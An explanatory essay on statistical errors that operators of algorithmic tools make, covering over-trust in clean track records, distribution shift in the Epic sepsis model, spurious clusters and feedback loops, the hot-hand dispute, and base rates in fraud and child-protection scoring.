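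A 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 101 doctors worked on cases that generalists had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the doctors' plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. Some doctors with access never used it, and many who did left out good recommendations. If the doctors had added all of the AI's recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the AI did. Distrust may explain only part of this, because the scoring also penalised brevity by counting any appropriate step a doctor did not write down as an omission.

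*Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) describes more direct evidence of distrust from a study of 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its predictions too little weight. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's prediction had high confidence. Uncertain predictions made the radiologists' performance worse.

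People and AI can also improve on each other's work when they are about equally accurate. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), the AI's first-choice diagnosis was right in 83.0% of cases and the specialists' in 83.7%. The specialists' rankings of possible diagnoses improved after they saw the AI's answer.

Most of these studies scored answers to written cases or images, and better answers may not quickly lead to better health. NIHR Birmingham BRC (2026) describes a large primary care trial in which an AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change short-term patient outcomes.

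### The price of teaching only suspicion

A course that describes only AI's failures may make operators override more often without making them better at choosing when. Suppose the operator who is right 80% of the time starts overriding a random half of all disagreements. If errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Tool's accuracy | Tool right when they disagree | Most that perfect overrides could add | Loss from random overrides |
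|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 59% | 12 points | 2.5 points |
| 95% | 83% | 4 points | 7.5 points |
| 99% | 96% | 0.8 points | 9.5 points |

Both changes are relative to always following the tool. As the tool improves, the operator has fewer errors to catch, and each unjustified override is more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A course written for an early version can therefore become harmful after an upgrade, even if it described that version accurately.

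The table counts all errors as equally bad. If leaving a child in danger is much worse than making an unnecessary visit, a care worker may reasonably override a "low risk" output on weaker evidence than they would need to override a "high risk" one.

Operators need to know how accurate the tool is on the kind of case they handle, and how accurate they are without it. Before overriding the tool, they can ask what information they have that the tool lacks, and whether it predicts the outcome. Angelova and colleagues similarly suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the most relevant factors missing from the algorithm, such as a defendant's finances when setting money bail.

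## Why a consistent record breeds too much confidence

Operators seldom have accuracy figures for their own kind of case, so they tend to judge a tool by how it has performed so far. The ICO's warning about "historical consistency" could cover three mistakes. A care worker may trust a score because the details in the file all support the same conclusion, because the tool has gone a long time without an error, or because it worked well under conditions that have since changed.

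### Details that agree with one another

People feel surer of a prediction when the information behind it is consistent. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) asked people to predict students' average grades from pairs of aptitude tests. The participants knew that all the tests predicted grades equally well, and that scores in one pair were highly correlated (students who did well on one test usually did well on the other) while scores in the other pair were unrelated. They were more confident predicting from the correlated pair.

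People are more confident predicting grades from two correlated scores than from two independent ones, yet the correlated pair predicts less well because the second score mostly repeats the first. Kahneman and Tversky called this unwarranted confidence the illusion of validity. They observed that it often persists in people who know about it. Interviewers, for example, can feel certain about a candidate while knowing that interviews predict performance poorly.

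A formula shows how much agreement is worth. If k indicators predict an outcome equally well, and every pair of them has correlation r, then together they carry the weight of this many independent indicators:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The table applies it to five indicators, each of which would explain 9% of the variation in the outcome by itself.

| Correlation between indicators | Effective number | Variation explained by all five |
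|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 9% |

More indicators of the same kind would hardly help. With a correlation of 0.8, the effective number can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25.

Several entries in the Smiths' file overlap in this way. Low income, unemployment and benefits largely describe the same circumstances, and a referral may have led to the earlier contact with children's services. The procedure fits all the model's weights together, so they account for overlaps that were common in past cases, but they cannot account for facts missing from the data, such as who made the referrals. If one neighbour made both referrals because of a single dispute, and the care worker counts them as one, the score drops from 90% to 77%.

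The care worker could also mistake the 90% for further evidence that confirms the file. The software calculated it from the same file, so the two are bound to agree.

Asking a second AI model may not provide independent confirmation either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Accurate models often agree because they are right, so the relevant measure is the correlation between their errors. This averaged 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine gave the same answer on 319 questions, and on 9% of those they contradicted the majority of 100 human annotators. People also disagree on many of the questions, but independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

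Newer models can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more independent models helps little if they are less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90% to 91.5%. The three strongest models alone scored 93%.

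### A long run without errors

Suppose a tool has made no errors in 300 cases. If its true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of n correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

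p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the error rate could still be 1%.

| Cases without an error | Rule of three | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The bound is the highest error rate that is still plausible after the run, and the true rate may be much lower. If the run includes one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. An operator who decides five cases a day needs 60 working days to see 300 cases, and more than two years to see 3,000. An update to the tool can make the earlier cases irrelevant.

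The strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases in which the error could have occurred. If only 20 of the 300 families needed an interpreter, the error rate for such families could be 14% even though the overall rate is below 1%. Similarly, only cases in which a child is in danger can show whether the tool misses such children. If 10 of the 300 children were in danger and the tool flagged them all, it might still miss as many as 26% of such children in future.

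The rule also assumes that operators notice every error. If they notice only a share d, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). Participants in *Bias in the Loop* caught 31% of the errors that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. At that detection rate, 300 apparently clean cases are compatible with an error rate of about 3%.

The care worker trusts the model because its last thirty flags all looked right, but about 14% of its flags are false alarms, so thirty correct flags in a row should happen only about 1% of the time (0.86^30). More likely, some were false alarms and nobody found out. The outcome is also partly self-fulfilling, because a flag counts as correct if the council takes the child into care, and the flag may influence that decision.

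A council that tries ten tools and buys the one with the best results should expect somewhat worse results afterwards, because good luck probably contributed to the winning score. This is regression to the mean, and Kahneman and Tversky found that people miss it even after studying it. They told graduate students in psychology about flying instructors who had noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for an excellent manoeuvre. None of the students suggested that a more ordinary performance tends to follow an excellent one, whatever the instructor says.

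### When the past stops resembling the present

A model's record describes the cases it has already handled. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones it handles now. The kinds of people may change, the outcome may become more or less common, or the same details may come to mean something different. In the Smiths' model, for example, every extra pound of income lowers the score. If incomes and prices both rise by 20%, the family is no better off, but the same software now gives a score of 85% instead of 90%.

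Shifts like this can add up over several years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008–2010. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, 11 of whom had sepsis, it would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than expected from its earlier performance.

The COVID-19 pandemic caused a much faster change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model made by the software company Epic Systems. In each of the eight weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case, 9–10% of patients triggered an alert on a typical day. Three weeks after that case, 21% did. The number of daily alerts had risen by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched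 the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But nothing in the eight steady weeks beforehand suggested that alerts would increase.

An operator or manager can test for such a change by tracking how often the tool raises a flag. Suppose a council's model flagged 10% of families last year and 36 of 200 (18%) this month. If nothing had changed, chance would typically move the monthly figure by about two percentage points (the square root of 0.10 × 0.90 / 200), so a rise of eight points is very unlikely to be chance. The rise does not show whether the model has become less accurate, and accuracy can also fall while the number of flags stays the same. A new policy on taking children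 into care could cause this, and the council would need at least six months to find out, because the model predicts what happens within six months of a referral.

Small changes in working practice can matter too. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) describes a hospital where the data shifted because the number of certain blood tests changed. At two other hospitals, an upgrade to a different blood test caused no detectable shift.

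Moving a tool to a new place raises the same problem. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's model, the one Sánchez describes as missing two-thirds of sepsis cases, on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76–83%, but the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts the result at 63%.

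Distribution shift explains at most part of this gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but answered a different question. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test that used only data from before patients had received any tests or treatment. In that test, the model did no better than a coin toss. Much of its good record had apparently come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

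The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's scores in outside tests ranged from 47% to 83%.

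Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. The new version scored 82–92%, against 65–84% for the original. However, patients' scores were still not comparable between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Even then, only 13–26% of the patients who triggered an alert would have sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

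### How a good run changes the operator

A long run of correct outputs can make operators check less and so miss the errors that eventually come. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises two lines of Spatola's research on this. In the earlier experiments, advice from a human expert influenced people's decisions more than advice from an algorithm, but outside advice in general changed how people judged their own decisions and whether they revised them. In later work, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think a question through. When the system then gave wrong guidance, people who relied on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

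Spatola's summary gives no numbers, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Other evidence is mixed. The radiologists in the mammography experiment often followed wrong suggestions after ten correct ones, but they all had the same opening run, so the experiment can't show how much it contributed. In *Bias in the Loop*, making the first three figures correct had no clear effect, though three is a very short run.

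If operators check a tool less as it improves, the better tool may do little to improve decisions. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and the operator catches 60% of its errors, so that 2% of all decisions are wrong because of the tool. A new version is wrong in only 2% of cases, but the reassured operator catches just 10% of its errors. The share of wrong decisions is then 1.8%, almost the same as before.

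Some decline in checking is reasonable. If one output in 50 is wrong and each check takes 20 minutes, finding an error takes nearly 17 hours on average. That may be too long for sorting letters but justified when a child could be in danger. The greater problem is that less checking also makes the record look better. If an operator properly checks only 30 of 300 outputs and finds no errors, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, rather than the 1% limit that 300 clean checks would support. If the operator then checks even less because no errors have appeared, the record will look clean however often the tool is wrong. One way to measure how many errors operators catch is to plant some.

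### What to ask about a track record

Suppose a vendor tells the council that its model missed no child in danger in 2,000 cases elsewhere. A trained operator should know to ask:

- **How many cases could have contained this error?** If 40 of the 2,000 children were in danger, the claim rests on 40 cases, and the model could still miss 7% of such children.
- **How did anyone learn the right answer?** If nobody followed up the families without a flag, nobody would know about the misses.
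- **What counted as right?** "In danger" could mean that a court later removed the child, or that a social worker found injuries. The same model can do well by one definition and badly by the other.
- **Had people already acted when the model produced its score?** If social workers had already opened an investigation, the model may only have repeated their suspicion.
- **Where and when did the cases occur, and with which version?** Results from a rural county in 2023 may not hold for a city today.
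- **What were the worst errors?** AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that an improvement in average performance can hide rare but severe failures.

If the vendor cannot answer, the council can collect some evidence itself by having staff assess randomly chosen unflagged families without seeing their scores. If they assess 60 families and find no child in danger, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of unflagged families with a child in danger. In a council with 2,000 unflagged families, that could still be 100 families. Lowering the bound to ten families would take about 600 assessments.

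## Clusters that mean nothing

The second misjudgement on the ICO's list is the belief that any cluster of data points must mean something. During the flying-bomb attack on London in 1944, many people said that the bombs were landing in clusters. Clarke, an actuary at the Prudential insurance company, tested the claim in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution* (1946). Clarke divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted the hits in each. The 537 hits averaged 0.93 per square.

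If every bomb was equally likely to land in any square, wherever the others had landed, the Poisson distribution predicts how many squares would have no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. When the average is m, the share of squares with k hits is:

share = e^−m × m^k / k!

Here k! means 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1. With m = 0.93, the share of squares with no hits is 39.4%, or about 227 squares.

| Hits in a square | Squares predicted by chance | Actual squares |
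|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226.7 | 229 |
| 1 | 211.4 | 211 |
| 2 | 98.5 | 93 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 35 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 1.6 | 1 |

Clustering would have produced more squares with no hits or with many than expected by chance, and fewer in between. Clarke found no sign of this. Hits falling at random would match the expected counts less closely than these did 88% of the time.

But 229 squares had no hits while 43 had at least three, and people living in those 43 could easily have believed that someone was aiming at them. The mathematician William Feller, who reprinted the figures in a textbook, remarked that randomness looks like clustering to an untrained eye. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019) describes a common explanation, which Tversky and Kahneman called belief in the law of small numbers. People expect even a small sample to resemble the whole it comes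 from, so they expect random events to be spread more evenly than they are. When they see a cluster, they look for a cause, and they can usually find one because every neighbourhood has something unusual about it.

Clarke chose an area where the average density of hits hardly varied, so the test doesn't show whether the bombs favoured that part of London over others. The counts also don't show which squares were next to each other. The web page *Poisson Distribution* shows this by rearranging the same counts into an obvious cluster.

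### One hundred districts

Suppose a council has 100 districts that each average two incidents a month, and nothing makes one district worse than another. The Poisson formula predicts the following for a typical month.

| Incidents in a district | Districts expected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 |
| 6 or more | 1.7 |

Any one district has a 1.66% chance of six or more incidents, but the chance that at least one of the 100 districts has that many is 1 − (1 − 0.0166)^100, or about 81%. In most months, some district will have at least three times the average by chance alone.

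A manager who picks out that district after seeing the counts has almost no evidence of a problem there, though the same counts would be good evidence if the manager had named the district in advance. Statisticians call this mistake the Texas sharpshooter error, after a joke about a man who fires at a barn, paints a target around the tightest group of holes and claims to be a marksman.

The more comparisons someone makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look remarkable by chance. This is known as the multiple comparisons problem. A dashboard that shows only the worst district hides the other 99 comparisons. If it updates every month, about 20 counts of six or more will occur by chance in a year. Breaking the incidents down by type, or trying different boundaries, adds more comparisons.

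One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. To keep the risk of any false alarm in a month below 5%, each district's risk can be at most 0.05%, which means raising a flag only at nine or more incidents. But a higher threshold also misses more real increases. If the true average in one district tripled to six, a threshold of six would catch it in 55% of months, but a threshold of nine in only 15%. As with the Smiths' score, someone has to decide whether false alarms or misses are worse.

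### Groups that software creates

Some software sorts cases into groups, which a council might use to find "types" of family. The most common method is k-means, where k is the number of groups the user asks for. The software places k centres among the data, assigns every case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. If the user asks for four types of family, it will return four, whether or not the families fall into four distinct types.

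*Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) describes DBSCAN, a different clustering method that finds dense regions, sets the number of groups itself and can leave isolated cases out. But *Assessing One-Dimensional Cluster Stability by Extreme-Point Trimming* (2025) points out that neither method tests whether cases lie close together by chance.

Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026), in *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, ran k-means on simulated data, so they knew whether the data contained real groups. Each dataset had 2,000 cases with six measurements. They tried two to ten groups and chose the number with the highest silhouette score, which compares how close cases are to their own group and to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means clear separation, and a score near 0 means almost none.

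In random data with no groups, the best number of clusters was ten, the largest number tested. The average profiles of the ten clusters looked different enough to be mistaken for real types, although the silhouette score was under 0.14. In data with five real groups, k-means found all five, with a score of about 0.82.

A report that the groups differ significantly does not show that they are meaningful. If the software used income to separate two types of family, their incomes were bound to differ. Pinto and colleagues cite work by Chen and Witten showing that ordinary significance tests produce too many false positives when the same data are used to define the groups and to compare them.

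### Checking the proposed subtypes of depression

Researchers have used clustering to look for biological subtypes of depression, which could help doctors choose treatments. In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues reported four subtypes based on brain scans of 220 patients. They selected the brain connections that correlated best with symptoms, combined these into two scores per patient, and clustered the patients by their scores. The subtypes also predicted who would respond to magnetic stimulation of the brain.

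In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) followed the same procedure with 187 Dutch patients who had depression, anxiety or both. The results initially looked just as impressive, with a correlation of 0.99 between the main brain score and a combination of symptoms, and three apparent clusters of patients. Dinga and colleagues then applied three checks that work for almost any proposed grouping.

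The researchers simulated 187 patients whose scores had the same spread and correlation as the real ones but came from a single bell-shaped distribution, with no separate groups. They ran the same clustering on the simulated patients, scored how good the clusters looked, and repeated the process many times. On one measure, 45% of the simulated datasets looked at least as clustered as the real one, and on another, 19% did. The real data therefore gave no good evidence of separate groups.

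They tested the correlation of 0.99 in a similar way, by shuffling the data so that each scan was paired with another patient's symptoms. In 64% of the shuffles, the procedure still found a correlation at least that high. The procedure had picked the 150 most promising of nearly 38,000 brain connections, which is the sharpshooter error on a large scale, and then fitted them to only 187 people.

**Stability under resampling.** If groups are real, small changes to the data should not rearrange them much. Dinga and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 187 times, leaving out a different patient each time, and patients moved between clusters. Drysdale and colleagues had also tested stability, but only after selecting the connections, so their test could not detect instability in the selection.

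However, passing this check proves little. When Pinto and colleagues simulated correlated measurements with no groups, k-means split the data into the same two halves on every run. Real measurements are often correlated, so stable but meaningless groups could be common.

Dinga and colleagues built the scores from nine-tenths of the patients and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been tested. The correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.07. This tested the scores used to form the clusters, not the clusters themselves, and patients from a different hospital would have been a harder test.

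The failed replication does not prove that the original four subtypes are false. The Dutch patients were less ill, some had only anxiety, and they filled in a different questionnaire. Drysdale and colleagues also had some evidence from 92 further patients, whose symptoms matched those of the subtypes they were assigned to from their scans. But Dinga and colleagues did show that the procedure can produce near-perfect correlations and tidy clusters even when the data contain no real relationship or subtypes.

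Researchers also disagree about the check against noise. *Response to* (2022), a reply to critics of another psychiatric subtyping study, argues that there is no agreed definition of a cluster, so nobody can say what data without clusters should look like. That is a fair objection to relying on a single simulation, but it also makes it harder to claim that any clusters are real.

Cluster analysis can also miss subgroups that exist. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle, 2022) reports simulations in which popular methods detected subgroups reliably only when their centres were about four standard deviations apart. Adding cases beyond 20 to 30 per subgroup did not help.

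Later studies of depression have tested their subtypes more thoroughly but differ on how many there are. *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression* reports two, checked on five outside datasets, while *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* reports six, which responded differently to treatment. The counts may differ because patients vary along a continuous scale that researchers can divide in several places.

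Dinga and colleagues argue that the underlying scores would then be more useful than the subtypes. With subtypes, a slight change in score could move a patient across a border and cut their predicted chance of responding to treatment from 80% to 20%. An operator who sees only a label such as "type 2 family" can't tell whether the family is typical of that type or just over the border.

### How a false hot spot seems to confirm itself

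Suppose about five incidents happen in each of the 100 districts every month, and inspectors find two of them on average. One district records six by chance, so the council doubles its inspections there, and the inspectors start to find about four a month. The original flag now looks correct because the district has twice the recorded rate of its neighbours, although nothing in it has changed. The flag would also look correct if the council had sent leaflets instead, because they would probably have got the credit for a fall that was only regression to the mean.

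*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the first of these effects in software that decides where to send police. In the paper's simplest model, one officer patrols one of two areas each day. The software picks the area at random, with each area's chance proportional to the crimes already on record there. Any crime the officer finds goes into the record, while crime in the other area goes unrecorded.

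If both areas have the same crime rate, the patrols should end up evenly split, but the split instead depends on the starting records and chance in the early days. If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, almost all patrols eventually go to the second, and the difference in the records becomes much larger than the real one.

Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. For the two areas with the most recorded incidents, the drug-use estimates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

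Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the software ignores 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in area B. If the crime rates are equal, the record then grows at the same pace for both areas, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. In the simulations, this brought patrols close to the right shares. The correction assumes that patrols' and residents' reports reflect the true crime rates, but they acknowledge that real crime reports are often skewed.

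A similar loop could affect child protection. If more professionals visit a street because it was flagged, they will notice more there and make more referrals, which will produce more flags.

### Real streaks and the hot-hand dispute

Operators could also over-apply this lesson and dismiss every cluster as chance. Some clusters have causes, such as an infection passing from one person to another. Statisticians, too, can wrongly call a pattern an illusion, and the best-known example is from basketball.

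Many players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had 26 college players take up to 100 shots each. Players scored only slightly more often after three hits in a row than after three misses, and the difference could have been due to chance. For the next three decades, textbooks cited the hot hand as a classic illusion.

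In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) found an error in that comparison and explained it with three tosses of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, they looked only at the tosses that come straight after a head and calculated what share of them are heads.

| Sequence | Share of heads after a head |
|---|---|
| TTT, TTH | no such toss |
| THT, HTT, HTH | 0 |
| HHT | 1/2 |
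| THH, HHH | 1 |

Six of the equally likely three-toss sequences have at least one toss that follows a head. The share of those tosses that are heads averages (0 + 0 + 0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, which is below one half even though each toss is independent of the last. The average is low because each sequence counts equally, so the two heads that follow a head in HHH together count for no more than the one tail that follows a head in THT. Of all eight tosses that follow a head, exactly half are heads.

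The 1985 study averaged across players in the same way. For a player who always has a 50% chance of scoring, 100 shots should on average show a hit rate 8 percentage points lower after three hits than after three misses. The study found a rate 3 points higher after hits, which was therefore evidence of streaks. Correcting for the bias raised the average difference to 13 points, and 19 of 25 players did better after hits.

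The dispute continues because individual players' results are noisy. When Ritzwoller and Romano tested all 26 players and allowed for multiple comparisons, only one, who made 16 shots in a row right after missing 15 of 18, had a clearly non-random record. They concluded that the experiments were too small to measure how streaky most players are. Miller and Sanjurjo also accept that players and coaches probably see some hot hands that are not there, though the hot hand can still be real.

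Larger datasets can reveal modest effects. Bozhidarova, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *From streaks to synergies*, compared the order of wins and losses in 7,054 professional basketball games with randomly shuffled versions of each team's season. Winning streaks of six games were about 15% more common than in the shuffled seasons, but losing streaks were not clearly more common. The extra winning streaks need not come from confidence or momentum, since a team may have had all its best players fit for a few weeks.

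### What to do with a flagged cluster

Suppose a dashboard flags a street with four referrals in one month. If the street normally has one referral every two months, four or more in a month should happen by chance only about once in 48 years. But if the council has 500 such streets, at least one will reach four by chance in 58% of months. The operator should find out how many streets, periods and types of event the software compares, and how many flags it would raise by chance alone. An analyst can estimate this by shuffling past referrals among the streets and counting the flags.

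The operator should also read the four referrals, because these calculations assume that the referrals are independent. One angry neighbour could have made all of them, or they could concern four children in the same family. The street may have more families than the others, or staff may have started visiting it more often. If the cluster is a "type" that software created, the operator can ask whether anyone has compared it with noise, tested its stability and found it again in new data, because without those checks the type is at most a convenient label.

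Any remaining explanation needs to be tested on data other than the data that suggested it. In the example with 100 districts, a district that reached six incidents by chance has a 1.7% chance of reaching six again the next month, compared with 55% if its true average has risen to six. For a fair test, the council has to keep the number of inspections the same or count only incidents that other people report.

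The families in the four referrals should not have to wait for that test. Each referral should be assessed on its own facts, and quickly if a child may be in danger. But the care worker should not treat a fifth family on the street as high-risk because of the other four, since a street's rate is weak evidence about any one household.

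## Applying a group statistic to one person

A score uses more details about a family than a street's referral rate does, but it is still a group statistic, because it estimates how often an outcome occurred in past cases with similar details. The operator has to use that estimate to decide a single case.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, which comes to 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones. The chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is therefore about 15%, not 90%.

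| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged claims, or about 15%, are fraudulent. A flag still raises the chance of fraud from 1% to about 15%. But an operator who treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse more than five honest people for every fraudster.

*Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* describes two related errors that lead to the wrong answer. The inverse fallacy is confusing the share of fraudulent claims that the software flags (90%) with the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent (15%). Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to how rare fraud is. Professional experience does not reliably prevent these errors. In one study the paper cites, 79% of 160 gynaecologists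 failed a similar problem about breast cancer screening.

The share of the same software's flags that are correct would depend on how common fraud is. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, 67% of its flags would be correct, but if only 0.1% of claims were fraudulent, about 2% of its flags would be correct. A vendor's figure for correct flags therefore applies only where the outcome is about as common as in the vendor's test.

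A probability such as the Smiths' 90% already takes the base rate into account, so the care worker should not adjust for it again. But that base rate comes from the developers' data and may differ from the rate in the council's area. If the developers had fitted the model to equal numbers of children who did and did not go into care, but only 10% of referred children in the council's area went into care, the correct figure would be 50%.

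### Whole numbers instead of percentages

The table uses natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from one population. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* describes an experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 24 experienced physicians how likely a patient with a positive screening test was to have colon cancer. They knew that 0.3% of people had the disease, that the test detected half of cases, and that it gave a false positive for 3% of healthy people. Their answers ranged from 1% to 99%. The correct answer is about 5%, since among 10,000 people there would be 15 true positives and about 299 false ones. When another 24 physicians received the information as counts, 16 gave the correct answer.

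The average benefit is smaller. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems when given natural frequencies and 4% did when given probabilities. In the paper's own experiment, many participants who were given natural frequencies converted them into probabilities and then got stuck.

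Counts make it easier to see which group is part of which, according to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. In the benefits example, the 90 frauds are plainly among the 585 flagged claims. But *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference* notes that no single way of improving this kind of reasoning has worked consistently across tasks, formats and groups of people.

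Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) point out in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* that natural frequencies may also be less suitable when several tests follow one another. Odds are a possible alternative. Before the flag, the odds of fraud are 1 to 99. The flag is 18 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones (90% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 99, which is again a probability of about 15%. If the operator then finds a discrepancy that is six times as common in fraudulent claims, the odds become 108 to 99, or about 52%. This works only if the discrepancy is independent of whatever caused the flag. If the software flagged the claim because of the same discrepancy, the operator would be counting it twice.

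Operators do not need to do these calculations for every case. The screen could show that 90 of the last 585 flagged claims turned out to be fraudulent.

### Why the most accurate tool may be useless

A vendor may quote any of four measures. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall, or sensitivity, is the share of frauds that the software flags. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest claims that it flags. The table compares four versions of the benefits software with different thresholds for a flag.

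| Version | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises a flag | 0% | 0% | none | 99.0% |
| High threshold | 60% | 1% | 38% | 98.6% |
| Original threshold | 90% | 5% | 15% | 95.0% |
| Low threshold | 98% | 20% | 5% | 80.2% |

The version that finds no fraud is the most accurate, because 99% of claims are honest. Each version that catches more fraud is less accurate than the one before. Accuracy counts a missed fraud and a false alarm equally, and the false alarms far outnumber the misses.

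The low threshold catches eight more frauds than the original but flags another 1,485 honest claimants. That could be reasonable if a flag means a quick look at one document, but not if it stops someone's payments.

### Confidence intervals and score bands

If the office investigates all 585 flagged claims and finds 90 frauds, it can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of flags that are correct in the long run:

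0.154 ± 1.96 × √(0.154 × 0.846 / 585)

This gives an interval of 12.5% to 18.3%. The "95%" means that if the office repeated the exercise with many sets of claims, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. It does not mean a 95% certainty about any one claimant. With a hundred times as many claims, the interval would shrink to between 15.1% and 15.7%, but the operator would know no more about whether the next flagged claimant is honest.

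Software can also calculate an interval for an individual prediction, as Leslie recommends. If the Smiths' score were 90% with an interval of 75% to 97%, the past cases would be compatible with any rate in that range among families with the same recorded details. A wide interval often means that the data contained few similar families. Even when the interval is narrow, the outcome can be very uncertain. With a precise estimate of 50%, for example, the care worker has no reason to expect one outcome over the other. The interval also doesn't usually account for mistakes in the file, facts missing from it, or changes since the developers collected the data.

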